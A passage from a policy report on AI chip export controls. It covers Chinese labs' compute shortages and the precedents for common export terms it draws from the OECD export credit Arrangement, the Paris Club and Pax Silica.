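Many laboratories have also rented American chips in other countries, which the November rule now restricts. Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, relies heavily on overseas capacity. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that capacity entirely, and data centres in China could not make up the shortfall. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might slip to mid-2027. Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. It is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chip makers about training on their processors.

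This forecast comes from one unnamed person and assumes a complete cut-off. But BIS will consider applications case by case, and some operators that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission. The rule has been in force for less than three weeks, which is too short to show how much it will slow anyone down.

Another delay is harder to attribute to chips. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model of about three trillion parameters. One source blamed better American defences against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, and said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains that distillation mostly helps developers refine an existing model,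 so blocking it slows interim updates, while losing rented chips disrupts the long initial training runs needed for new flagship models.

Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. Such improvements would let Chinese laboratories get more from the chips they have.

Running models is also straining China's chip supply. In November DeepSeek began refusing to reopen conversations idle for more than seven days. It also cut the maximum input to about 40,000 characters and set a daily limit on use, citing a shortage of computing power, according to CNews' *DeepSeek не хватает мощностей. Старые диалоги отключают, суточный лимит заканчивается моментально* (2026). Stored conversations take up scarce chip memory, so dropping idle ones makes room for active users. World Journal's *中國算力不足 DeepSeek功能降級*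 adds that DeepSeek charges developers half price outside peak hours. DeepSeek also plans a data centre with at least 160,000 Chinese chips, part of which could open at the end of 2027.

A jump in demand caused much of this shortage. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model processed nine times as much text in one week of October as it had the week before. Few companies could handle such an increase. But the rationing shows that Chinese suppliers have no spare chips for foreign customers, even for the work their chips do best.

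How long this lasts depends partly on what happens in 2027. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that the year would be critical for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs. Xu expects many Chinese developers to start training on the 950DT that year. Chan thinks the new restrictions will widen the American lead in the near term but could leave Chinese laboratories less exposed to foreign controls later.

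### If Chinese chips become good enough for most buyers

Suppose that by 2030 Huawei has enough memory to sell its chips freely abroad, but they still can't handle the largest training runs at a reasonable cost. Most governments and companies want to run models, perhaps after adapting one to a local language, and a Chinese system would be good enough for that. If the Malaysian company serves banks and ministries, American and Chinese hardware might cost it about the same. An extra $20 million for the inspections and reports required with American hardware could then be enough to make it buy from Huawei.

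By contrast, a laboratory that wanted to train a frontier model on the same site would pay $1.25 billion more for hardware if it switched to Huawei, based on the figures in the table. It would accept demanding conditions to avoid that cost, so exporters could keep strict terms for the largest clusters long after they had lost the power to impose them on other buyers.

The natural response would be to raise the threshold and require little more than a customer check below it. But companies could still use the unsupervised sites to train smaller models and to run a powerful model at scale, for instance to operate thousands of AI agents at once. A government worried about cyberattacks by such agents would gain little from controlling training alone. Exporters could try to keep smaller buyers under the terms by offering cheaper credit, but Chinese state lenders could offer cheap credit too.

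Huawei's chip shortage leaves most buyers without a large-scale alternative to American chips for a few years. Washington could use that time to extract as much as possible from each buyer, or to settle terms that buyers would still accept once they had a choice. The first course would give Malaysia and its neighbours more reason to switch to Huawei when it can supply them.

### Whether China could accept narrow terms

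China and the United States have begun to talk about AI, but the talks reported so far include no agreement on chip exports. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the Axios report *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, at a meeting planned for the day the new chip rule took effect. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account called for AI to stay "always under human control".

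China will not help the United States keep chips from Chinese companies, so it could not accept the licensing floor as a whole. It might accept narrower terms that require each exporting government to mandate protection against theft at very large data centres, notify the other governments before approving one, and pass on reports of serious incidents. China could apply these duties to Huawei's exports without joining an American-led group.

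China would also give up few sales by keeping to the terms during the present shortage, because Huawei has too few chips to win many from rivals even by undercutting the terms. If Bernstein is right and a surplus appears in 2028, China would have more sales to give up, so Beijing may be easier to persuade before then.

Washington has less to offer China in return. Waiving the American licence review would attract Taiwan or South Korea, but it would be worth far less to a Chinese exporter whose buyers want to avoid American rules altogether. The United States could instead promise not to penalise countries that buy Ascend chips under the common terms. That would remove a legal risk for Huawei's customers, but it would be hard to defend in Congress, which is trying to tighten controls on China.

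## Do voluntary financing limits hold? The export credit Arrangement

Exporting governments have kept common limits on state-backed loans since 1978 under the Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits, a non-binding agreement administered at the OECD. They have never persuaded China to accept the limits. The Arrangement's record is the best available test of whether the financing half of common minimum terms would hold, because each participant could win orders by lending more cheaply than the others.

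### What the participants promise

The Arrangement has eleven participants: Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Switzerland, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and Taiwan have never joined.

According to the January 2026 text published by the OECD, the agreement is not a legal act of the OECD, and a participant can leave by sending an email and waiting 180 days. It provides for no court or fines. A participant that suspects another of offering overly generous terms tells the secretariat, and the other government has two working days to explain its offer. Any participant can then request a meeting within five working days, and the disputed terms can't take effect until the meeting is over.

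The rules cover loans, guarantees and insurance for exports when the repayment term is two years or more, except for exports of military equipment and farm commodities. No annex deals with chips, servers or data centres, so the general terms apply to them. The table shows what those terms would mean for a $1 billion order of AI servers for the hypothetical data centre in Malaysia.

| Term | Limit in January 2026 | The $1 billion order |
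|---|---|---|
| Down payment | At least 15 per cent of the export contract | $150 million |
| Support for the exported goods | At most 85 per cent of the contract | $850 million |
| Support for local costs, such as construction | At most 40 per cent of the contract in high-income OECD countries, 50 per cent elsewhere | $500 million |
| Repayment period | The useful life of the goods or project, up to 15 years | Depends on how long the servers last |
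| Interest on fixed-rate state loans | Government bond yield plus one percentage point | 5 per cent if the bond yields 4 per cent |
| Risk premium | A minimum that depends on the country, the buyer and the length of the loan | Varies |
| Advance notice | Ten days for loans of more than ten years and for certain exceptions | None for an ordinary five-year loan |

The minimum interest rate is the market yield on a government bond in the loan's currency plus a margin, currently one percentage point. The bond's maturity depends on the length of the loan. For a five-year loan drawn all at once and repaid in yearly instalments, the formula gives three years (half of five, plus half a year). The minimum applies when a state lends at a fixed rate or subsidises a bank that does. If an export credit agency only guarantees a bank's loan, the bank sets its own rate.

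This interest rate is the same for strong and weak borrowers, so the agency has to charge separately for the risk of default. The participants sort countries into eight risk categories and also sort buyers by risk. A formula then uses both categories and the length of the loan to set a minimum premium. In rich countries, where private lenders are active, agencies use market prices as the benchmark instead.

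The limit on repayment periods is looser for chips than it looks. The period may match the useful life of the exported goods "or, as appropriate" that of the project they are for. A lender could argue that the project is the whole data centre, whose building and power supply will outlast several generations of chips. In the earlier example, a rival agency offered the Malaysian company a 10 per cent down payment and ten years to repay. The Arrangement would forbid such a small down payment, but the agency could defend the ten-year repayment period.

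Advance notice is the other weak point. An agency must warn the others before it commits more than about $13.5 million for longer than ten years, or before it uses certain exceptions, such as reducing the premium because it can seize the equipment. An ordinary loan of ten years or less needs no warning, however large it is, and other agencies learn of it from a report afterwards. A rival that suspects something can ask, and should get an answer within seven days. But in the incentive model, notice before the buyer commits is what removes the gain from undercutting, so an annex on chips would have to require it for loans of every length.

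### What a generous loan is worth

Suppose an agency lends $1 billion and the buyer repays the principal in equal yearly instalments. Over five years, the buyer pays interest on balances of $1 billion, $800 million, $600 million, $400 million and $200 million, which add up to $3 billion. A rate one percentage point below the market therefore saves the buyer $30 million. Over ten years the yearly balances add up to $5.5 billion, and the same discount saves $55 million. In general, a discount of s on a loan of L repaid over n years saves

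L × s × (n + 1)/2.

If the buyer discounts future savings at 6 per cent a year, the two figures fall to about $26 million and $44 million.

A longer repayment period is worth even more to a company short of cash. Extending repayment from five years to ten cuts the first year's principal by $100 million, while lowering the interest rate by one point saves only $10 million. An agency that wants to win a data-centre order would therefore do better to lengthen the loan than to cut the rate, so limits on chip financing would have to be strictest on the repayment period.

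The lender takes on more risk in exchange. After five years, the borrower still owes $500 million on the ten-year loan. If the original $1 billion loan covered 85 per cent of the price, the servers cost $1.18 billion new. Their resale value would cover the remaining debt only if they lost less than 16 per cent of their value each year. If they lost 30 per cent a year, they would be worth about $200 million. A five-year loan is much safer because, at that rate of loss, the resale value falls roughly as fast as the balance.

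Nobody can yet be sure how long current chips will earn money. The four-year-old H100 still powers some of the largest American AI data centres, and Chinese companies were still trying to buy the similar H200 in 2026. This points to a useful life of at least four years, although Chinese buyers want older chips partly because they cannot legally import the newest ones. But the B300 has 3.4 times the TPP of the H100, so an owner with limited electricity or floor space may replace the older chip long before it fails. A limit of four or five years would fit this evidence far better than one of ten.

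Even a five-year limit would need tighter rules on instalments. If a buyer's revenue will arrive late, as it might at a data centre still looking for tenants, the Arrangement lets an agency delay the first repayment for up to 24 months. No more than 30 per cent of the principal may fall due in any six-month period. The Arrangement also caps the loan's average life, but never below six years, so the cap can't affect a five-year loan. The buyer could repay 10 per cent after two years and 30 per cent each after four, four and a half and five years. Just before the second repayment, it would still owe $900 million on chips that were almost four years old. The agency would have to justify this schedule and give ten days' notice of it.

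### How governments wrote rules for particular industries

The participants have set separate terms for unusual goods before. Governments agreed terms for ships in 1969, nine years before the Arrangement, and terms for nuclear power plants in 1984. Both sets of terms became annexes to the Arrangement in 1986, along with a new one for civil aircraft, according to the OECD's *Evolution of the Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* (2026).

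The nuclear annex allows a buyer up to 22 years to repay a loan for a plant, but only four for the first load of fuel and two for later loads. An annex on compute could separate long-lived sites from short-lived equipment in the same way, allowing 15 years for a data centre's building and power supply and four or five for its servers. Lenders could then not use the life of the building to justify a long loan for chips.

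Negotiators could adopt the aircraft annex's method of shortening loans as equipment ages. The usual maximum is 12 years for a new aircraft. For a used aircraft that serves as security for its own loan, the maximum is ten years if the aircraft is one year old and five if it is more than eight years old. Loan terms for chips would need to shorten much faster with age, but the same method would work for second-hand servers, which poorer countries may buy as richer ones upgrade.

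The aircraft annex also brought in Brazil, a rival exporter that has never joined the main agreement. Brazil and Canada, which both make passenger jets, had fought over export credits at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Those disputes led the participants to rewrite the Arrangement in 2003 so that outsiders could apply it more easily, and Brazil joined a new aircraft annex in 2007. Taiwan or China could in principle join an annex on chips in the same way. Brazil's case suggests that a government is more willing to join after a dispute has shown it the disadvantages of staying out.

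Annexes can be temporary. Ten governments agreed on terms for satellite ground stations in 1972. The participants made those terms an annex in 1986 and dropped them two years later. An annex for railways lasted from 2014 to 2023. The participants could therefore write an annex for today's accelerators and drop it if the technology changes.

Participants can act faster through a "common line", an agreement on special terms for one transaction or a particular set of circumstances, which needs no annex. Other participants have 20 days to respond to a proposal, plus another eight if some have not answered, and silence counts as consent. The terms take effect three days after the secretariat announces them, last for two years and can be renewed. A five-year limit on server loans could be in force about a month after someone proposed it. But one participant can block a common line, and it would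 not apply to lenders outside the Arrangement.

### Whether lenders keep to the rules

All the original participants are still in the Arrangement, either separately or through the European Union. They have stayed for a long time even though they are rivals and could withdraw by email, but membership alone doesn't prove compliance.

The clearest evidence of restraint comes from the rules on tied aid, which is cheap finance given on condition that the recipient buys the donor's goods. In 1991 the participants barred it for richer developing countries and for most projects that commercial lenders would fund. They also required any remaining tied aid to contain a subsidy of at least 35 per cent, which makes it too expensive to use routinely to win sales. EXIM's *Report to the U.S. Congress on Global Export Credit Competition* concludes that these rules have worked well, and notes that no participant's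 offer has faced a challenge since 2009. However, some exporters may have given up complaining. American companies told EXIM that by the time it could match a foreign aid offer, the buyer's negotiations were usually too far advanced.

Agencies' finances also suggest that, as a group, they have not been competing to undercut one another on the price of risk cover, since doing so would probably have lost them money. Business at OECD's *Towards a More Coherent and Competitive Export Finance Framework* (2026) cites figures showing that agencies have collected premiums worth 87.9 billion special drawing rights since 2009. (A special drawing right, the IMF's unit of account, is worth about $1.35.) Claims and operating costs over that period came to 58.4 billion, before subtracting the part of the claims that agencies later recovered. These totals can't rule out underpriced cover in individual deals.

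Trade law also helps the Arrangement's limits hold. WTO rules require premiums to cover an agency's long-term costs and losses, and the OECD describes the 2010 premium rules as partly designed to protect agencies from WTO challenges. A lender that follows the Arrangement therefore gets some legal protection as well as its rivals' goodwill.

Total lending shows how much official finance the rules reach. EXIM's figures, in billions of dollars, cover loans, guarantees and insurance of two years or more:

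| Year | Export credit inside the Arrangement | Export credit outside it | Other official support | Arrangement's share of export credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 67 | 49 | 112 | 58 per cent |
| 2019 | 74 | 42 | 90 | 64 per cent |
| 2022 | 67 | 11 | 74 | 86 per cent |
| 2025 | 99 | 24 | 75 | 80 per cent |

The Arrangement covers a larger share of export credit than it did a decade ago, but a few very large deals can move these figures. In 2025, cruise ships accounted for most of Italy's increase in lending under the Arrangement, and one nuclear project accounted for most of France's. Without the two countries' combined increase of about $17 billion, total lending under the Arrangement would have fallen that year. The figures also rely mainly on what agencies choose to report. When Germany corrected its numbers for 2024, the worldwide total fell by almost $7 billion. The figures show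 which loans agencies place under the rules, but not whether each loan complies with them.

"Other official support" matters for AI because governments can use it to avoid the limits without breaking them. It includes loans for a company's foreign investments and "untied" loans, which don't require purchases from the lender's country. Canada, Italy and South Korea, all covered by the Arrangement, regularly use untied loans. A government that wanted to help its cloud company build in Malaysia could finance the project as a foreign investment, and none of the limits on down payment, tenor or premium would apply. A floor for compute would have to cover any state loan that pays for chips, however the loan is classified.

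### China's lending and the failed talks

China's two export credit agencies, China Eximbank and the insurer Sinosure, account for nearly all the export credit outside the Arrangement. Beijing began encouraging companies to expand abroad in 2000. In 2013 it launched the Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of overseas infrastructure that gave the agencies a larger role. Some projects failed and borrowers defaulted, so Chinese regulators tightened risk rules in 2017. EXIM estimates that the agencies' lending peaked at about $39 billion in 2018.

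China's export lending was about $23.5 billion in both 2024 and 2025. China was the largest export lender in 2024, according to Global Trade Review's *US Exim urged to tackle content rules and staffing issues*, but Italy overtook it in 2025 with $26.4 billion. Credit outside the Arrangement has therefore more than doubled since its low point in 2022, though it is still half its 2016 level.

The decline since 2018 is partly because Chinese state-owned companies now pay for more overseas projects themselves or borrow from state-owned banks instead. EXIM tracks such deals in ten sectors, including AI and semiconductors, and found that their number more than doubled between 2018 and 2019 and has averaged about 50 a year since. The count includes Huawei's deals, although Huawei is a private company. An agreement that bound only the two export credit agencies might not cover a loan from a state-owned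 bank to a foreign buyer of Huawei's servers.

EXIM may also have missed some lending. Neither Chinese agency answered its request for data, so it pieced together their activity from news reports and commercial databases. China Eximbank's loans to foreign governments contain confidentiality clauses, which make the loans' terms hard to find out.

The United States tried to bring China into a common system. In 2012 the two countries launched the International Working Group on Export Credits to write rules for all the main exporters. The group operated outside the OECD and had 18 members, including Brazil, India and Russia. After six meetings the US government believed the group had made significant progress, according to a White House statement reposted in ECA Watch's *US China economic negotiations include new export credit guidelines* (2014).

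On 19 November 2020 eleven members suspended the technical talks. The US Treasury's *Joint Statement on the Temporary Suspension of the Technical Negotiations* (2020) attributes the suspension to wide differences on basic questions, especially how much lenders should disclose about their terms. The signatories also wanted the rules to cover services as well as goods, and wanted lenders to respect international standards on how much debt a country can bear. China, India, Indonesia, Israel, Malaysia, Russia and South Africa did not sign, according to The Star's *Western governments suspend talks on new export credit rules* (2020).

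Ten of the eleven signatories already belonged to the Arrangement, and the other, Brazil, belonged to its aircraft annex. After eight years of talks, no government outside the OECD's lending rules had joined the statement. The signatories stopped negotiating because of a dispute over disclosure, which common minimum terms need more than anything else, though the statement gives only their side. An agreement limited to very large chip sales would require China to disclose far less than the working group wanted. China might accept that more easily, but China Eximbank would still have to give up some of its secrecy.

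### Pressure to loosen the limits

After the talks stalled, governments turned to reforming the Arrangement itself (Global Trade Review, *Attention turns to OECD Arrangement reform as government export credit talks stall*). They launched that reform in 2020 and finished it in 2023, according to the European Commission (2024).

The reform mostly made the terms more generous. It raised the general maximum repayment period to 15 years, from 8.5 in high-income OECD countries and 10 elsewhere. It also lowered minimum premiums on long loans to weaker borrowers, and extended the limit for nuclear plants and many climate projects from 18 years to 22. Before 2023, a server loan to Malaysia could run for at most ten years, however long the lender expected the chips to last. Now only the rule on useful life keeps such a loan below 15 years.

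All the participants agreed to the change, so none of them broke a promise. Participants can loosen common limits this way, especially when they are losing orders to an outsider. The heads of the G7 export credit agencies have already called for more flexibility in the next revision.

In June 2026 Business at OECD, which represents employers' federations, proposed going further:

- Agencies could support up to 95 per cent of an export contract instead of 85 per cent. The 15 per cent down payment would stay, although a buyer who has paid 15 per cent has only 85 per cent left to finance.
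- Support for local costs could reach 50 per cent of the contract in high-income OECD countries and 100 per cent elsewhere.
- All projects that meet certain green or social standards could have up to 22 years to repay and pay lower premiums.
- The rules would make room for cloud services and pay-per-use contracts, which have no single delivery and no fixed repayment schedule.

For the $1 billion server order, the first two changes would raise the maximum official support from $1.35 billion to $1.95 billion. The last change would let a company that rents out computing power get state-backed credit without exporting any hardware. Lenders would then need to know who rents the chips as well as who owns them.

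The federations also describe matching as "often ineffective in practice". Before matching, an agency must make every reasonable effort to confirm that a state is behind the rival offer, and international tenders move quickly. Lenders outside the Arrangement often keep their terms secret, so confirmation may come too late or not at all. This weakens matching as the main deterrent against undercutting common minimum terms, because a Chinese lender has little to fear from a response that arrives after the buyer has signed. Matching should work better among participants, who have to answer one another's questions.

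### From price limits to security conditions

The Arrangement's record is fairly encouraging for a price floor among governments that share information. Each government saves public money when the others keep to the limits, so the limits serve its interests even without enforcement. The floor has lasted for almost half a century, although participants have lowered it when competition grew and outsiders still lend on their own terms.

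Governments would have less self-interest in keeping to a security condition on chips than in keeping to financing limits. A government that skips a customer check saves effort and may win the sale, while much of the harm from misuse could fall on other countries. Compliance would also be harder to judge. Participants can read a loan agreement to see whether the down payment meets the 15 per cent minimum, but they may disagree in good faith about whether a buyer with a Chinese parent company is dangerous. And a check that was adequate on the day of the sale can become worthless when the data centre takes on a new tenant.

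The Arrangement has one rule about where goods end up. An agency may not support a contract with a buyer outside the destination country if the main aim is to get better repayment terms. The rule protects the lenders' limits on credit and has nothing to do with who will use the goods.

The Arrangement's closest precedent for a security condition is the ban on financing coal-fired power stations. The participants tightened the terms for coal in 2015 and agreed in October 2021 to end support for new plants that don't capture their carbon emissions. The ban shows that they can refuse to finance a whole category of exports for reasons other than price. But it came six years after the first restrictions, about as long as Nvidia took to go through three generations of chips. A coal plant is also easy to recognise before the lender commits, and its purpose won't change when a new customer buys the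 electricity.

The coal ban has a possible loophole that an annex on chips should avoid. The Arrangement treats matched financial terms as complying with its general provisions, which include the ban. A participant might therefore claim that it could finance a banned plant because China had offered to. The annex would need to state that participants may match only the price and length of a competing loan, never its lack of safeguards.

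The financing floor's rule against lending before the exporter has a licence would be about as easy to check as the coal ban. The lender would only have to confirm that the licence exists and covers the sale. Licensing officials would still have to investigate the buyer, so lenders would not have to agree on which buyers are dangerous.

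## Can a group without fixed membership bind anyone? The Paris Club and Pax Silica

The Arrangement limits only the lenders that have joined it. The Paris Club is an informal group of creditor governments that agree joint relief for governments that cannot repay their debts. It has no treaty or legal status, and a ten-person team of French Treasury officials runs its secretariat. The Club also tries to influence lenders outside the group, through the countries that owe those lenders money. Some chip exporters would likewise remain outside an agreement on common minimum terms, and participating exporters might be able to influence them through the buyer in a similar way.

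### Who belongs to the Paris Club

The Paris Club is only partly open. It has 22 permanent members, mostly rich countries but also Brazil and Russia. Other creditors can take part in individual cases with fewer rights, according to its *Governance and members* page.

| Status | Who holds it | Can it block a decision? | What data must it share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent member | 22 governments | Yes | Whatever other members request |
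| Prospective member | South Africa, since 2022 | No | Its claims, in a restructuring it joins |
| Ad hoc participant | China since 2013, India since 2019, Hungary since 2024, and others for single cases | No | Its claims, in a restructuring it joins |

According to the Paris Club's *Ad Hoc Participants* page, an outside creditor can join a negotiation only if the permanent members and the debtor agree. Once it joins, it has to act with the group for that debtor. Kuwait, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates have all taken part on this basis, accepting the rules for particular cases without taking on duties towards other debtors. Similarly, a government that approved one large chip sale under common minimum terms would accept those terms for that sale only.

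Ad hoc participation can also lead to membership. Brazil and South Korea took part case by case for several years before becoming permanent members in 2016.

Paris Club decisions need consensus only among the creditors taking part. According to the club, a permanent member with no claims on the debtor may attend as an observer but does not join the negotiation. Russia therefore shouldn't be able to hold up relief for a country that owes it nothing, whereas in the Wassenaar Arrangement it can veto a control on goods it does not make. Exporting countries could copy the Paris Club rule by giving a say on a particular sale only to governments whose companies have a pending offer to the buyer.

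### How the Club reaches outside lenders

A country that wants debt relief must first agree a reform programme with the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The country's funding gap under that programme determines how much relief creditors need to give. In confidential discussions, the Club's members then compare data on what each is owed and negotiate terms for that country alone.

The debtor also promises to seek terms at least as favourable from its other creditors, including banks, bondholders and governments outside the Club, a principle called comparability of treatment. The terms need not be identical. The Paris Club compares creditors' concessions by looking at the present value of each creditor's claim, the average time it waits for repayment, and the payments it receives during the IMF programme.

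Suppose a country owes a foreign government $20 million a year for five years and owes a group of bondholders the same. At the 5 per cent discount rate the Club uses for low-income countries, each claim is worth $86.6 million today. The government agrees to postpone every payment by three years without extra interest. The bondholders want to be paid on time, so they accept $16 million a year instead of $20 million.

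| Measure | Government | Bondholders |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in present value | 13.6 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Extra waiting time | 3 years | None |
| Fall in payments over a four-year IMF programme | 75 per cent | 20 per cent |

The government collects its full $100 million, but the three-year delay reduces the present value by 13.6 per cent (1 − 1.05⁻³). The bondholders lose more in present value and give the country less help during its IMF programme. The Club would have to judge, without a formula, whether the two efforts are comparable overall. It can also exempt small debts, and it generally leaves out short-term trade credit, according to the Paris Club's *What does comparability of treatment mean?*.

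If the debtor gives another creditor a better deal, a claw-back clause lets the Club's members cancel their relief, making the whole amount due at once. Other creditors are also under pressure to settle, because the IMF can keep lending to a country that has stopped paying them, provided the country negotiates in good faith. A creditor that refuses to settle may therefore go unpaid.

Since 1956 the Paris Club has completed about 500 agreements with more than 100 countries, covering over $600 billion of debt, according to its *2025 Annual report*. This is strong evidence that creditors find it useful to act together. It is weaker evidence that the relief worked well, because an average of nearly five agreements per country means that many debtors returned for further agreements.

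### Contracts written to keep the Club out

China became the world's largest official creditor without becoming a permanent member of the Paris Club. It has been an ad hoc participant since 2013, which leaves it free to stay out of any particular restructuring.

*How China Lends* (Gelpern, Horn and colleagues, 2022) examined 100 loan contracts, worth $36.6 billion, that Chinese state-owned lenders signed with governments in 24 developing countries between 2000 and 2020. Close to three-quarters had what the researchers call a "No Paris Club" clause, in which the borrower promised to keep the debt out of any Paris Club restructuring and any comparable treatment. A borrower that later went to the Club had to break its promise either to the Chinese lender or to the Club.

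Every post-2014 Chinese contract in the sample also contained or referred to a broad confidentiality clause, and most of these clauses barred the borrower from disclosing any terms unless the law required it. Only 2 of 142 contracts with other lenders had anything similar. In 30 per cent of the Chinese contracts, the borrower had to keep a special bank account from which the lender could recover its money. Other creditors might not know about such an account, so they could overestimate what the country had left to pay them.

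The sample is small compared with the more than 2,000 loans that China's state lenders have made to developing countries, and all 142 comparison contracts came from Cameroon. But each Chinese lender used standard forms for all its borrowers, so the clauses are probably common. The researchers did not establish that courts would enforce them. Borrowers might hesitate to break even an unenforceable clause, because they may want another loan from the same bank.

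The Club and the Chinese lenders were using the same method. Each side had the borrower promise something about its dealings with the other.

### The Common Framework and Ethiopia's debt

In November 2020 the Paris Club and the G20, which includes China, agreed to jointly negotiate debt relief for low-income countries. Their agreement, the Common Framework, adopted comparability of treatment. Each debtor's government creditors form a committee, and China and France have co-chaired several.

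Ethiopia's case shows the steps. Astewaye Woldemichael, an adviser at its finance ministry, describes them in the Paris Club's annual report:

1. Ethiopia asked for relief in February 2021.
2. Its official creditors formed a committee that September, with China and France as co-chairs.
3. Ethiopia and IMF staff agreed a reform programme in July 2024. The creditors could not formally discuss terms before then.
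4. The creditors agreed the main terms in March 2025.
5. They settled a memorandum of understanding in the middle of that year and finished signing it in January 2026.
6. Each creditor government then had to sign its own agreement with Ethiopia to change its loans. France was first, in February 2026, and five had signed by May.

The deal covers $8.4 billion of debt, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Paris Club Says Debt Restructurings Need Improvement* (2026). It lowers the debt's present value by 12.5 per cent, extends the average repayment time by three years and reduces payments during the IMF programme by 34 per cent. A three-year delay would itself lower the present value by about 12.5 per cent, so the creditors seem to have helped mainly by accepting later repayment.

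Thomas Revial, the Club's co-chairman, says Ethiopia and its creditors took one year to reach the memorandum. That is about right when counted from the IMF agreement, but Ethiopia had asked for help more than three years before that agreement. Woldemichael attributes much of the earlier delay to events in Ethiopia and to the talks with the IMF, so the creditors were not the main cause.

The creditors are more responsible for delays in the last step, completing the individual agreements. The memorandum set a deadline for Ethiopia to do this but none for the creditors. Payments under the new terms should have begun in December 2024. Because some governments had still not signed by June 2026, Ethiopia was building up arrears and expected to owe two years' payments in a single year. Woldemichael nevertheless considers the framework more efficient than any alternative, because Ethiopia could negotiate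 with one committee.

The creditors now take less time to promise enough debt relief for the IMF to start lending, which is the stage they control most directly. IMF and World Bank officials give the times in the same report.

| Country | From IMF staff agreement to creditors' assurances | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zambia | About ten months | Some official creditors had still not signed, six years after the process began |
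| Ghana | Five months | Nearly complete, with a few commercial lenders left |
| Ethiopia | Two months | Five official creditors had signed, and talks with other lenders continued |

Creditors have restructured more than $45 billion of debt under the Common Framework in five years. Zambia and Ghana used comparability to reach agreements covering almost all the debt they needed to restructure. An informal group can therefore bring a large outsider into joint decisions, but the Paris Club had to share control to do it. China joined the Common Framework as a co-chair, with far more influence than an ad hoc participant has.

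China's attitude to comparability also seems to have changed. In the Club's report, Xuan Changneng, a deputy governor of China's central bank, calls for strict enforcement of the principle and complains that some bondholders have threatened to sue. Chinese lenders once wrote contracts to avoid comparable treatment, but now that they give relief alongside other governments, they lose money if private creditors hold out. But Xuan also argues that the debts of state-owned companies should not count as public debt, especially if the government has not guaranteed them. Excluding these debts would shrink the pool of loans subject to joint relief.

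### Why chip exporters have less reason to cooperate

Large creditors cooperate partly because they recover less otherwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country owes two governments $100 million each and can pay $120 million in total. If both settle for $60 million, it can pay them. If either insists on the full $100 million, the country can't pay them both, so it defaults and each government recovers only $40 million.

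A small creditor can still gain by holding out. If a supplier is owed $10 million and the two governments settle for $55 million each, the country can pay the supplier in full. Comparability of treatment is most useful against creditors like this one, whose refusal would not prevent a deal.

Chip exporters, by contrast, compete before the sale, so one exporter's refusal gives another a chance to win the order. A government that undercuts the others suffers no default as a result, and any harm from misuse may come only years later.

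A chip buyer is also less dependent than a debtor country. Creditors can impose joint conditions on a country that can't pay its debts because it needs the IMF's money and has few other sources. A profitable data-centre company can choose among suppliers or delay the purchase. There is also no international institution for chips comparable to the IMF. The nearest substitute is American jurisdiction over most advanced chips, which a single government controls and can use for its own ends.

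Finally, creditors can withdraw debt relief by making the old debt payable again. Exporters can refuse further shipments to a buyer that breaks its promises, but the buyer keeps the chips it already has.

### What exporters could borrow from the Club

The Club's rule on data is the easiest to copy. A creditor has to disclose its own claims before it can join a restructuring. Exporting countries could likewise share refusal notices and lists of large installations only with governments that supply their own. Small exporters would gain the most, because they have the least information about buyers. The rule might also attract countries that host data centres. Malaysia, which had to ask Washington in December who was importing Nvidia's chips, could offer its customs records in return.

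Exporting countries could also jointly agree conditions with the buyer. If the hypothetical Malaysian data centre bought from three countries, it would sign one memorandum on tenants, security and reporting, and each government would put those terms into its own licence. Ethiopia's experience suggests setting deadlines for the licensing offices as well as the buyer, since one slow government could leave a finished building without servers.

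The exporters could begin without a complete standard text. The G20 and the Paris Club published a template memorandum for the Common Framework only in May 2026 (U.S. Treasury Department, 2026), more than five years after the framework started and after creditors had worked through four countries' debts. Since July the Club has also published tables showing which individual agreements governments have signed, according to its *Archives 2025* page. A similar table for chips could show which exporters had put the agreed conditions into their licences, without revealing the price or the customer's plans.

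Comparability of treatment would be the most valuable Paris Club principle to adapt, because it could cover chips from suppliers that never accept the common terms. The Malaysian company would promise to apply the same tenant checks, security and reporting to every AI chip on its site, whoever sold it. If it later added 5,000 Huawei chips, the same conditions would apply even though China had not agreed to any terms. If the company broke its promise, the exporters could stop further deliveries and a state lender could demand early repayment.

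This would work only while the company still wanted more chips from those exporters or owed them money. A buyer that used only Huawei chips would never sign the promise. Huawei could also respond as China's lenders did and require the buyer to keep its installation secret. Before approving a sale, licensing offices should therefore ask whether the buyer has signed anything that would prevent it from reporting. A buyer could lie, but a false answer would give the exporters clear grounds to act.

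### Pax Silica's several lists of signatories

Pax Silica is the nearest current equivalent to the Paris Club for AI. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 to strengthen the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Governments can sign some of its texts and not others, so it has no single list of members.

| Text | Date | Signatories | Main subject |
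|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 at launch, 25 by August 2026 | Secure supply chains and investment |
| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 | Wider access to AI and pro-growth regulation |
| San Francisco Declaration | 15 November 2026 | 10 at first | Protection of technology and infrastructure |

The first two counts come from ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*. The seven original signatories were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Some early accounts gave higher numbers, such as the Atlantic Council's eleven, possibly because more governments attended the launch than signed. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates took part without signing, and Taiwan was a guest, according to Asia Times.

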